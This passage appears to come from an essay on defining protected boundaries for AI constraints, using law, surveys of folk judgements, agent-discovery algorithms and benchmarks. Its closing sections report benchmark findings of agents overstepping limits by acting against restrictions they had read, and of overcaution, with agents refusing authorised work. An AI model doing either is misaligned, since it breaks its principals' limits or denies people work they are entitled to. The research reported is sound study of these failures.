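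In 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states, considered revising its 1980 definition of death. Lewis and colleagues proposed letting doctors declare death even if the brain still regulates hormones. Omelianchuk and colleagues wanted to define death by brain injury that permanently removes the capacity for consciousness, spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. Some physicians proposed abandoning brain death altogether. The drafting committee could not find enough agreement and paused its work that September, which left the 1980 wording in place.

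### Rulings after the event and verdicts in advance

The three courts that considered the stabbing reached three different conclusions about the same assumed facts. The trial judge found no homicide, the Court of Appeal thought that murder and manslaughter were both possible, and the House of Lords allowed only manslaughter. A legal system can tolerate such disagreement because higher courts correct lower ones and the last ruling guides later cases. The man stayed acquitted of killing S, however, because under this procedure an acquittal stands whatever the higher courts decide.

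The Lords also chose to leave many questions open. The Attorney General had asked about three kinds of injury and three possible intentions. Lord Mustill thought a full treatment of every combination belonged in a textbook, and he wanted to leave the rest "to a time when they call for decision in practice". Lord Hope declined to say what would follow if an attacker deliberately injured the fetus itself.

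The designer of an AI constraint can't do this. Whenever the system considers an action, the constraint has to permit it, forbid it or send the question to somebody else, before any court has heard the case. The system will still do something when it meets a combination of circumstances the designer didn't consider. Even refusing to act may lead to a death, as it would have in the case of the twins. A trial judge who gets a boundary wrong has decided one dispute, which the loser can appeal, but every copy of an AI system may repeat the same mistake until its developer corrects it.

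Courts can also rule before anyone acts. The Manchester hospital treating Jodie and Mary applied for a ruling on 18 August 2000, before operating. The first judge gave permission a week later, and the Court of Appeal delivered its judgment on 22 September. A designer could copy this by telling an AI to stop and ask when it is unsure where a protected thing ends. This would be a good rule for an AI surgeon when the operation can wait five weeks, but the AI in the vehicle with failed brakes has no time to ask. The rule also depends on the system detecting that a case is unclear, so it would not help if the system confidently treated a ventilated patient as a corpse.

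In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared deciding what is forbidden in advance with deciding it afterward. Under a rule such as a speed limit, drivers know what is forbidden before they set off, while under a standard such as "drive with reasonable care", a court decides much of that after the crash. Rules take more work to write, since somebody has to settle the details, but less to apply. Kaplow concluded that they are worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. On this argument, a designer should write detailed rules for incisions, injections and locked doors, which an AI in the relevant job would encounter every day. Conjoined twins are so rare that a vague standard with a duty to consult would do better than working out a rule for every possible pair.

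A language model can apply a standard on the spot, at little cost. A developer could tell it to respect whatever people customarily regard as part of a person, the wording that helped Fisher, and let it judge plates, canes and wheelchairs case by case. The developer would not have to foresee every object. But unlike a judge, the model would decide without hearing from both sides, and it would act before anyone could appeal.

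### Taking the boundaries from existing law

A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* proposed using the law's own boundaries and thought this would make AI systems easier to deploy. Developers could "match current legally protected boundaries" without limiting themselves to laws they could derive objectively. The commenter did not think every boundary had to come from law, and guessed that boundaries that emerge without anyone's choice might be enough for preserving life.

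The American law of death counts against this guess, because doctors, legislators and philosophers have failed to agree on when there is still a life to preserve. The commenter also asked whether even the carbon dioxide in someone's breath might cross another person's boundary. A court would not treat ordinary breathing in a shared room as a battery, because people accept such contact as a normal part of life.

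Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop a much broader version of the proposal in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for but refuse to break the law for them. They think programmers no longer need to translate a few statutes into computer code, as earlier scholars had mostly imagined, because current systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, which they compare to the invention of the corporation as a legal person.

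In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Noam Kolt and colleagues (2026) extend the programme. They want AI systems to obey laws and to use methods of legal interpretation when reasoning about what to do. They also look to legal concepts as models for making AI reliable and trustworthy. The methods of interpretation may be the most useful part for boundaries, because Ward had no statute about conjoined twins to obey and had to decide how far an old definition of live birth reached.

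A constraint of this kind would be reason-neutral about composition. An AI would respect the Whanganui River's ownership of its bed because Parliament enacted it, and would need no opinion on whether rivers are wholes. Its verdicts would also be the same under every theory of composition, as long as the law didn't change. If legislators changed their minds about brain death after reading Shewmon, the AI's instructions would change only because those legislators had changed the law in the usual way.

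Some disagreements between courts would not matter to such an AI either. The judges who disagreed about S were deciding which further crime the man had committed. The stabbing was a serious crime against the mother on every view, so an AI that obeyed criminal law would not have needed to know whether S was part of her mother to refuse to do it. Many legal disputes about boundaries concern the name of an offence or the size of an award, and an AI that is only deciding whether to act can ignore them. It could not ignore the questions about the twins or the ventilated patient, because whether it may cut depends on the answers.

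However, legal boundaries depend on their purpose, so the law does not give the AI a single set to copy. Under property law, the plate in Fisher's case presumably belonged to the hotel, but under the law of battery it counted, for the moment, as part of his person. A fetus in England has no legal personality of its own and cannot be the victim of murder, but Parliament has protected it by statute since 1803. If someone asks an AI when a fetus gets its own boundary, the correct legal reply is to ask what the answer is for. This is less tidy than one boundary around each protected thing, but an AI that can read the law could probably handle it.

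Legal boundaries also depend on jurisdiction. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after a surgical complication. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the religious exception allowed treatment to continue, and she received a second death certificate in 2018. An AI running her ventilator during the move would have needed to know which state's law applied at each point, and perhaps whether someone legally dead in one state could become legally alive by entering another.

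Even within one place, competent readers may understand the same text differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues (2025) point out that developers already govern AI systems with principles written in ordinary language, but without the appeals and settled methods that courts use to deal with ambiguity. Using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, they tried rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the interpreter how to read them. Both made a panel of simulated interpreters agree more often about whether a response followed the rules. This is encouraging for everyday cases, but interpreters can agree on a wrong answer, and the scenarios were not about boundaries. The result therefore does not show that an AI would recognise a case like the twins' as one that the drafters of the old wording failed to foresee.

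Another objection is that the law permits too much. Texas law would probably have let the club's manager humiliate Fisher without touching the plate. In most of the United States, a stranger who watches someone drown has no general duty to help. Legislators could leave such gaps partly because one rude or indifferent person can do limited damage, but millions of copies of an AI could exploit the same gap at once. O'Keefe and colleagues do not present obeying the law as a complete account of how an AI should behave, so a developer could treat the law as a minimum and add further constraints.

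Bad laws are harder to deal with, because adding constraints to a law does not cancel what it requires. Many American states once required racial segregation, and an AI built to obey their laws would have enforced it more consistently than people did. *Law-Following AI* emphasizes constitutional law, which gives some protection, since courts can strike down an unjust statute. But the United States Supreme Court held segregation constitutional in 1896 and did not reject the doctrine for public schools until 1954. In the meantime, people who ignored the segregation laws, or broke them openly in protest, helped change them.

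## Surveys of what people count as one thing

The Texas judges who ruled for Fisher took their account of custom from a summary of American law, not a survey. A designer who wants to base a constraint on a convention would need better evidence that people share that convention. Researchers have asked ordinary people when several objects make up one thing and when a patient on a ventilator is dead.

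### Handshakes, mice and rocks

Philosophers often reject a theory of composition because it conflicts with common sense, but they disagree about what common sense holds. Rose and Schaffer (2017) tried to settle this by experiment in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and "teleological" means concerned with purposes.) They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each a short story to read.

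In one story, two political rivals seal a deal with a handshake, and two onlookers argue about whether this has created a new, larger object made of both rivals. Participants marked which onlooker they agreed with on a scale from 1 (no new object) to 7 (a new object), with 4 meaning neither was right. The average was 2.48. Other participants also read that a sculptor would use the handshaking pair as a model, and their average was 4.86.

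The other stories worked similarly. A researcher superglues two mice together, and in some versions the pair detects explosives better than a dog. An avalanche leaves rocks all over a man's lawn, and in some versions he decides they look beautiful where they are, while in others he rearranges them. Rose and Schaffer also invented "gollywags", objects that nobody has seen before, and had a character join two of them to support his sore back.

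| Story | Answers analysed | Average without a purpose | Average with a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 55 | 2.48 | 4.86 |
| Gollywags | 115 | 3.85 | 5.15 |
| Mice | 204 | 3.00 | 4.70 |
| Rocks | 169 | 3.05 | 5.05 if left in place, 5.84 if rearranged |

Gluing the gollywags together instead of merely having them touch made no detectable difference, nor did giving the pair of mice a name. In another study, 68 participants considered a case in which a man ties two ropes together to drag an old water heater out of his yard. When the heater moved, 63% said that he had made a single, unified object, but when it stayed put, only 36% did.

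None of the main philosophical theories predicts these results. A nihilist would deny that either version of the handshake produced a new object, and so would an organicist, since two people shaking hands do not constitute a life. A universalist would say that Sally and Tom already made up an object before they shook hands. Some universalists think ordinary people would agree if someone explained the idea, so Rose and Schaffer had a character explain it at length. The 29 participants sided firmly with his opponent, averaging 1.88.

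Rose and Schaffer conclude that people's judgements about composition depend partly on purpose, though perhaps on other things too. They think this discredits the judgements, because psychologists have found that people, especially children, see purposes everywhere. Four-year-olds, for example, may say that clouds are for raining. They therefore advise philosophers to ignore what ordinary people think about composition.

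A constraint based on convention is less vulnerable to this criticism, because a convention can work without being true. British drivers keep to the left without believing that the left is the correct side. But people might stop following a convention if they thought it depended on a mistake, such as believing that a protected thing has a purpose when it has none.

### Doubts about the experiments

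Korman and Carmichael (2017), in *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, agree that the added details changed the answers but doubt that purpose is the reason. In most of the versions with a purpose, somebody also intends to make a particular kind of thing, such as a bomb detector or a back support, and this intention may have persuaded participants instead. To separate the two explanations, they suggest asking about a child who stacks her stuffed toys into an "animal pyramid" and insists that it isn't for anything.

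They also suspect that many participants had no real intuition and were trying to make sense of a bizarre question. Their notes give individual answers from the 28 people who read about the sculptor. Only 16 (57%) leaned towards saying there was a new object by marking a number above the midpoint, while seven chose the midpoint and five went below it. For the rocks without a purpose, 36 of 56 people leaned against there being an object and 11 leaned towards it. An average can show that purpose influences people even when a large minority disagrees, but a designer looking for a convention needs to know the size of that minority.

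Some of the wording may have hinted at the answer, since the narrator of the sculptor story calls Sally and Tom "a model". Participants also had to imagine the objects. One person might picture two mice glued side by side and running together, while another pictures one mouse's tail stuck to the other's belly. Korman and Carmichael suggest showing pictures to reduce this variation. Pictures might also change people's answers, since Rose and Schaffer allow that contact and cohesion could matter more when people see objects than when they read about them. If so, the people who label photographs to train vision models may judge what counts as one thing differently from the participants in these studies.

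Korman and Carmichael argue that philosophers can rely on their own intuitions in any case. Both have the intuition that the glued mice compose nothing, however well the mice detect bombs. This may be a reasonable way to do metaphysics, but two philosophers' intuitions do not establish a convention, so a designer would still need to know what the public thinks.

Participants in the experiments also judged only whether an object existed, not whether damaging it would be wrong. Someone who denies that the glued mice form a new object may still think gluing them was cruel. A rule protecting each mouse would not depend on that person's answer about the pair.

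### When the purpose changes

Later experiments have found that purpose influences a related judgement, whether something survives a change. In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity* (2025), Zeng and Rips asked 58 students about objects that had split in two, such as a tube used for pole jumping that becomes two smaller tubes, only one of which still works. Students rated a piece as more likely to be the original object if it kept the original function. A second experiment, with 32 students, had the same result. Zeng and Rips also describe an earlier study in which people were more likely to say that a dismantled computer still existed if its owner meant to put it back together. These studies don't directly replicate Rose and Schaffer's, but they make it less likely that the influence of purpose was specific to the handshake and mice examples.

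A community can also change what people think something is for. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe gave 800 participants stories about objects such as metal tubes made as drinking straws, which everyone in the town later agrees to use only as wind chimes. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants agreed somewhat more that the objects were for their new purpose (4.36) than for the original one (3.88). When asked what explained the objects' features, they favoured the original purpose by 4.92 to 3.09. In later experiments, present use, collective recognition and success at a function all influenced judgements of purpose.

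If people's judgements about wholes follow purpose, they are difficult for an AI to apply, because the answer can change without anyone touching the object. In the avalanche story, the answer changed when a man looked out of his window and decided that he liked the rocks, but an AI that scanned every rock before and after would have found no difference. Korman and Carmichael's explanation would not help the AI, because a maker's intentions are often not visible in the object either. On both accounts, the AI would have to learn about the people who made or use an object as well as about the object itself.

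People may have no judgement about unfamiliar things for an AI to learn. The average for gollywags without a purpose, 3.85, did not differ significantly from the midpoint, and Rose and Schaffer suggest that participants may have been neutral, undecided or confused. Unfamiliarity does not always have this effect, since people tended to deny that two unfamiliar creatures glued together made a new object. But if an AI finds a structure on the seabed that nobody has seen or used, guesses what it is for and works out its boundary from that, the AI is applying its own guess instead of a human convention. A safer instruction would be to leave the structure alone until people have decided whether to protect it.

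The rope study suggests another reason not to let purpose determine what a constraint protects. Fewer people counted the ropes as one object when the ropes failed to move the heater, but a patient should not lose protection because part of her body has stopped working.

### Whether a brain-dead patient is dead

Surveys about brain death concern the boundary between life and death, which already affects what surgeons may do. Where that boundary lies is partly a question about what counts as a whole, because the presidential commission defended the brain standard of death with a claim about the organism.

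Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004), in *Death and organ procurement*, surveyed 1,351 adults in Ohio by dialling random telephone numbers. The interviewers described three patients and asked whether each was dead. One was brain-dead, one was in a coma, and one was in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may open their eyes but shows no sign of awareness. Only the brain-dead patient was dead under American law. Of the respondents, 86.2% said the brain-dead patient was dead, 57.2% said the patient in a coma was, and 34.1% said the patient in a persistent vegetative state was.

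The margin of error for a random sample of this size is less than three percentage points, so chance does not explain why a majority called the comatose patient dead. People who agree to telephone surveys may still differ from those who hang up. Some comatose patients wake up, so the majority agreed on the wrong boundary. An AI that took its definition of death from majority opinion in Ohio could have let a surgeon remove the heart of someone who might have recovered.

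Even the 86% agreement about the brain-dead patient did not come from a shared understanding of the rule. Over 98% of respondents had heard of brain death, but only 33.7% believed that a brain-dead person was legally dead. *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, a US government summary of the survey, reports that 28% thought brain-dead patients could still hear. Researchers can reduce such confusion by explaining the facts first. The nationwide American survey in *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* (2025), for instance, began with a two-minute educational video. Disagreement that remains after an explanation is more likely to reflect people's values.

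People's views about who is alive also don't fully determine what they would permit. Under the dead donor rule, doctors must not kill a patient by taking organs. Yet 33.5% of Siminoff and colleagues' respondents would donate the organs of at least one patient they had classified as alive. Schmidt (2004), in *The Ohio Study in Light of National Data and Clinical Experience*, found the Ohio results strikingly consistent with a national study, and also reported that many people would donate a relative's organs once they concluded the brain injury was not survivable.

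Professionals were no more consistent. For *Ethical assessments of brain death and organ procurement policies*, DuBois (1999) surveyed 606 transplant physicians, coordinators, and medical and nursing students. Ninety-five percent supported the dead donor rule, but more than 60% also supported taking organs from certain patients who were not legally dead, such as babies born without most of their brain. If everyone answered both questions, more than half must have supported both the rule and an exception to it.

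Families deciding whether to donate a relative's organs may not rely on a definition of brain death. Siminoff, Mercer and Arnold (2003), in *Families' understanding of brain death*, studied 403 families of potential donors in Pennsylvania and Ohio. Whether a family could define brain death correctly was not associated with their willingness to donate. However, families who accepted, on hearing the diagnosis, that their relative was dead donated more often than those who thought death came only when the machines and the heart had stopped.

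In a more recent survey from Latvia, *Minds, brains, and hearts*, Neiders and Dranseika (2020) asked 1,416 people which criterion doctors should use to determine death. Preferences differed widely, with most participants choosing the loss of whole-brain function, the loss of higher-brain function or the loss of heartbeat and breathing. Participants also tended to choose less restrictive criteria for their own deaths than for those of their closest relatives, so a person's criterion may depend on who the patient is.

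The bioethicist Robert Veatch has proposed letting competent people choose the criterion for their own death. New Jersey's religious exception already partly allows this. An AI caring for a patient could follow her recorded choice, and people would then need to agree only on who decides, not on where the boundary lies. The designer would still have to choose a default for small children and anyone who had never chosen.

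### Divided populations and undecided people

Survey percentages do not show whether people hold firm opposing views or are each unsure. This distinction matters in a dispute about the Ship of Theseus, the story of a ship whose planks are replaced one by one while someone builds a second ship from the old planks. David Rose and colleagues asked nearly 3,000 people in 22 countries about a version of the story. They argued that it is a genuine puzzle because people feel drawn to two answers that seem inconsistent. Marta Campdelacreu and her colleagues replied in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) that the tests provide no evidence about whether it is a genuine puzzle. According to the summary in *Two Ships of Theseus*, their objection is that the data show sharp disagreement between people but not that any one person feels torn.

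A designer would respond differently in each case. If individuals are torn, a small change in wording might reverse the majority, so one survey is a poor basis for a rule. If they firmly disagree with each other, the result may be stable, but any single rule will override many people's convictions. Researchers could learn more about which case holds by asking the same people again later, or by asking how confident they are.

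Surveys can also miss a disagreement that has not yet had any practical effect. Before doctors had ventilators, a patient whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and her heart stopped shortly afterwards. Someone who thought death was the loss of brain function and someone who thought it was the loss of the heartbeat would have called almost all the same patients dead. A survey about ordinary deaths would have missed that they would disagree about a patient on a ventilator whose brain had stopped working but whose heart was still beating. People today may agree that a person is wherever her living body is, but if a machine could copy her mind, some of them might say that she was in the machine.

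## Experiments in which software finds or learns boundaries

Surveys can show a designer what people count as one thing, but an AI that follows a boundary-based constraint still has to find that thing in camera images, sensor readings or office records. Some researchers have written software that searches raw data for boundaries without using any human categories. Others have trained software on outlines that people drew or approved. More recently, researchers have tested whether AI agents doing office work keep to limits that come from permission or custom. Nobody designed these experiments to test a boundary-based constraint, so applying their results to one relies partly on argument.

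### Searching unlabelled data

Anyone who labels a column of data "player 1's position" has already decided that there is a player. A forum post of December 2025 describes a method called Unsupervised Agent Discovery, which tries to avoid this by starting from unlabelled numbers. The author tried it only on toy simulations, in which a few simple controllers share an environment and a program records every variable over time. The method has five steps:

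1. Discard the variables that show too little activity.
2. Estimate how much information the remaining variables carry about one another, and group them into N clusters on that basis.
3. Test whether each cluster has something close to a Markov blanket. If you know the cluster's present state, its next internal state and the next state of everything outside it should tell you almost nothing about each other. A tolerance, ε, sets how much leftover information is acceptable.
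4. If the clusters fail the test, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Sort the variables in each cluster into inputs, outputs and internal variables, and treat the rest of the world as external.

The author hoped to choose the tolerance so that the boundary falls where it best helps prediction.

Each failed test leads to fewer, larger clusters, so the method tends to merge entangled things. In the simulations, it soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted into a single agent. This is correct by the test's standard, since the agents were not independent of each other. But a nurse and a patient also interact, and the conjoined twins Jodie and Mary shared a blood supply. An AI that asked each agent it discovered for permission might ask only once for the two of them.

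The method also classed several solar panels as one agent. The panels were in different places and did not affect each other, but they all responded to sunlight in the same way. Suppose that each panel has a sensor and a motor, and that both are on when the sun shines and off when it doesn't, which happens equally often. A panel's sensor then carries one bit of information about its own motor and one bit about the motor of every other panel, so the records don't show which motor belongs with which sensor. The author found the result counterintuitive at first but later decided that it made sense. It makes sense for prediction, because one description covers all the panels, but less sense for a rule about damage, because a vandal can smash one panel and leave the others working. A rule that minimises crossings would count smashing ten panels as crossing one boundary.

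The author does not claim that the method can find agents in real data yet. It needs many samples, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. It also needs access to the insides of the agents it is looking for, which nobody has for human beings. The method was likely to miscategorize variables that seldom changed, so the author altered the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. A human body has many such variables, such as the immune cells that respond to a virus the person last encountered in childhood. Faster computers and more data might solve these problems, but the method still could not separate the solar panels, because they always behave alike.

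### Intervening instead of watching

Someone who threw a sheet over one panel would see that the others kept working as before. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions of this sort to search for agents, which it defines, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese usually on the left and give the mouse time to learn this,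 a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It should also switch to left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, because choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right.

The algorithm looks for such changes by holding all the variables fixed except two, altering one of them, and checking whether the other responds. It repeats this for every pair. The variables include ordinary ones, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and the mouse's own rule for choosing. The algorithm then cuts some of the links to find out what the mouse is pursuing. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means to cheese, which it pursues for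 its own sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the right diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally.

This test excludes rocks, which is difficult for definitions based on Markov blankets. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. But the test also excludes some beings that a safety constraint should protect. A patient under anaesthetic does not adapt to changes around her, but she needs her boundary as much as anyone else does.

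The test can also give different answers about one device, depending on whether the process that created it is included. A thermostat would not change its behaviour if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat the whole process of training an AI system by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the trained system by itself. Current language models are harder to classify because they can notice in the middle of a task that the rules have changed and adjust without retraining. Whether such a model counts as an agent by itself seems to depend on which part of it the modeller calls the mechanism.

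Kenton and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen the variables and divided them into ordinary ones and mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) discusses this weakness. The algorithm finds an agent in the causal model of the mouse when the model is written with mechanism variables, but not when the same model is written without them. A poor choice of ordinary variables would do as much harm, since variables tied to fixed locations would stop tracking the mouse when it moved, as happened with the grasshopper. Even when the algorithm succeeds, it outputs only a list of decisions and goals, which does not show where the mouse's body ends.

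### Boundaries that move

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, describe an algorithm that can follow moving things. At every moment, it labels each small element of a system, such as a particle or a point on a fuse, as inside an object, on the object's boundary or in the environment. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot pass from the environment to the inside without spending time on the boundary. The algorithm looks for the labels and a few summary variables that together account for the data most simply.

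As with Critch's definition, far too many candidates qualify, and allowing blankets to move adds many more. Beck and Ramstead concede that the mathematics of blankets is not enough by itself to pick out what people would want to count as objects, so they added the preference for simplicity.

In simulations of a burning fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and followed it along the fuse, even though the flame's matter kept changing. In some runs it labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame instead, but this explained the data less well. Critics had doubted that blankets could describe flames or organisms, because these constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. The result answers them well, at least for a simulated flame on a one-dimensional fuse.

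The other simulations are less reassuring for a designer. One was of Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end flies out. An older method with fixed blankets always picked the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new algorithm most often settled on one of two divisions:

- The swinging balls are the object and the balls at rest are the environment. The boundary exists only briefly, when they collide.
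- The balls at rest are the boundary. A ball swinging at one end is the object, and a ball swinging at the other end is the environment.

Beck and Ramstead note that both divisions correspond to ways people see the toy. But under the first division, a rule that protected the object would stop protecting a ball when it came to rest. Under the second, the rule would protect a ball at one end while treating an identical ball at the other end as part of the outside world. Another simulation contained only one moving point, which circled first around one centre and then around another. The algorithm labelled the point as object near the first centre and as environment near the second.

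Beck and Ramstead also simulated a cell made of particles that attract and repel each other. They allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five labels: one for the initial disorder, two for the membrane and two for the nucleus. When the membrane developed flagella-like structures, the algorithm gave it a new label. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching from one object to another. These labels describe the simulation sensibly, but a constraint that attached protection to labels might stop protecting a patient when her body changed enough for a new label to describe it better. The designer would need another rule to transfer her protection to the new label, and that rule would have to specify which changes a person survives.

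Beck and Ramstead judge labels by how useful they are for prediction and for compressing data, and do not suggest that the objects they find have "some kind of metaphysical significance". This makes the method reason-neutral, since a nihilist can accept useful labels. But a label's usefulness for prediction is no reason to protect what it refers to. Beck and Ramstead add that this version of the algorithm cannot be relied on for prediction, partly because its labels soon become uncertain when no new data arrive. This matters because an AI surgeon has to know whether an incision would cross a boundary before making it. Beck and Ramstead hope to remove this limitation in later versions.

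### Learning from outlines that people approve

Meta's Segment Anything, released in 2023, outlined the object at whatever point a user clicked in a photograph. A click often fits several objects; one on a surgeon's pocket could mean the pocket, the gown or the surgeon. The model returned three outlines, roughly for a whole, a part and a smaller part of that part, and gave each a score. The user could choose among them, so the designers did not have to decide which was the real object.

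*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that accepts short typed phrases. Given "striped cat", the model outlines every striped cat in a picture or short video. When it follows an object through a video, it still produces three candidate outlines for each frame, but it keeps only the one with the highest confidence.

Words do not remove the ambiguity. Carion and colleagues ask, for example, whether "mirror" includes the frame. They wrote guidelines to reduce such cases and let annotators reject phrases that were too ambiguous. For their main test, they had three people annotate each phrase and scored the model against whichever annotation it matched best. A model can therefore do well whether it includes the frame or leaves it out, as long as at least one annotator did the same.

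This is a fair way to test a photo editor, but it would be dangerous for testing an AI that handles patients. If two annotators included a man's artificial leg in his outline and a third left it out, a model that always left it out would score as well as one that always included it. A robot that relied on the model that left it out might remove the leg without asking him.

The main score, out of 100, combines how well a system tells whether a thing is in the picture and how well it outlines each instance. SAM 3 scored 54.1, the best earlier system 24.6 and people 72.8. On whether the thing was present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, people scored 0.94 and SAM 3 scored 0.82. On the outlines, people scored 77.0 out of 100 and SAM 3 scored 65.9. People agreed much better on whether a picture contained something than on which parts belonged to it. Careless drawing and crowded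 scenes may explain some of the disagreement over outlines, but a system that learns its boundaries from people can hardly be more certain of them than people are.

These people were annotators who followed Meta's guidelines, and software has increasingly taken over their work. At first, they accepted or rejected outlines that a model proposed. Carion and colleagues then trained a language model on those decisions to do the same checks, and moved the annotators to the hardest cases. This produced a main collection of 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases. No human checked a further collection of 1.4 billion outlines. SAM 3 therefore learned the convention of a fairly small group, which software copied and applied on a very large scale. That convention may well match what most people would say about cats and buses, but nobody has compared it with a survey like Rose and Schaffer's,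 in which people's answers changed with an object's purpose.

An outline in a picture also lacks most of the information a boundary-based constraint needs. An accurate outline of Emmit Fisher could omit the plate in his hand, although the Texas Supreme Court treated it as part of his person. No outline could show whether he had given someone permission to take the plate.

### Limits in office records and customs

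Agents built on language models can read about what is permitted, and researchers have begun to measure whether they respect it. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 110 harmless-sounding tasks in nine simulated workplaces, each with between several hundred and more than a thousand documents, messages and calendar entries. In one task, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting to put an employee on a formal improvement plan. The agent may book the meeting but must not reveal the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read.

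The limits were explicit, implicit or social. Explicit limits were stated in the records, for instance in meeting notes. The agent had to combine several records to find an implicit limit, as when two files that the user calls duplicates turn out to differ. Social limits came from ordinary expectations about privacy and tact and were not written down anywhere.

Each agent attempted every task five times, and Li and colleagues counted a task as safe only if the agent caused no violation in any attempt. An agent could always stop and ask the user instead of finishing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was safe on 72.7% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. For each kind of limit, the table gives the number of tasks on which each agent violated a limit of that kind at least once in five attempts.

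| Agent | Explicit (61 tasks) | Implicit (23 tasks) | Social (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 (34%) | 5 (22%) | 4 (15%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 (64%) | 13 (57%) | 17 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 (77%) | 14 (61%) | 23 (88%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54 (89%) | 20 (87%) | 26 (100%) |

No agent had its best results on written limits, though these might seem the easiest to respect. The agents seldom missed the relevant document. In 121 of the 161 failures on written limits, the agent found the restriction and then acted against it. In another 34, it treated an approval as covering something that nobody had approved. In almost all the failures on unwritten limits, the agent had the facts it needed but did not infer that there was a limit. Li and colleagues found no case in which an agent inferred an unwritten limit and then ignored it.

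An agent that doesn't notice a limit needs better judgement or clearer rules, but writing more rules will not help much if the agent has read the rule and breaks it anyway.

The percentages do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues kept tasks on which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The same model judged the results, and on a sample of 300 attempts it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. Li and colleagues also point out that the reviewers and authors were mostly researchers and engineers in an American workplace, so the agents that did well on social limits were following that group's customs. Different answers would be needed in, for example, an office where everyone knows everyone's salary.

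BARC-Bench has another limitation that matters for the surgeon. An agent that stopped and asked about everything would get a perfect score. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested for this kind of excessive caution by writing four versions of each task:

- an ordinary task that is clearly allowed;
- a task that looks risky but is authorised;
- a task that looks routine but is not authorised;
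- an openly harmful task.

All four versions use the same tools and follow the same general course, so an agent that handles the ordinary version but refuses the risky-looking one is probably reacting to how the task looks. Surgery on a consenting patient would be an extreme example of a task that looks risky but is authorised. Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on 1,000 families of tasks. The table shows some of the results.

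| System | Completed authorised tasks that looked risky | Acted safely on unauthorised tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Most of these systems rarely act without permission, but they often refuse tasks they are permitted to do, rather like the overzealous protector that worried davidad. The uncensored version of Qwen, an open model from China, completed far more authorised tasks than the other version but also far more unauthorised ones, which suggests that refusal training works partly by making a model more cautious in general. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many of the authorised tasks, so the trade-off is not fixed.

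Even within one family of tasks, an agent can also be cautious without understanding which requests it should refuse. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that refused to publish something it was authorised to publish, but complied with a routine-looking request that led towards the public harassment of a particular person.

Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent had found out so far. Across ten systems, this raised completion of risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on routine-looking unauthorised ones by 5.4 points. GPT-5.5 went from 28.7% to 57.8% on the authorised tasks and stayed at 99.5% on the unauthorised ones, but its safety over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

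Software again did the scoring. Human and automatic scores for safety were within one point of each other in 96.7% of comparisons, but the scale had only four points, and a single point could separate a pass from a failure.

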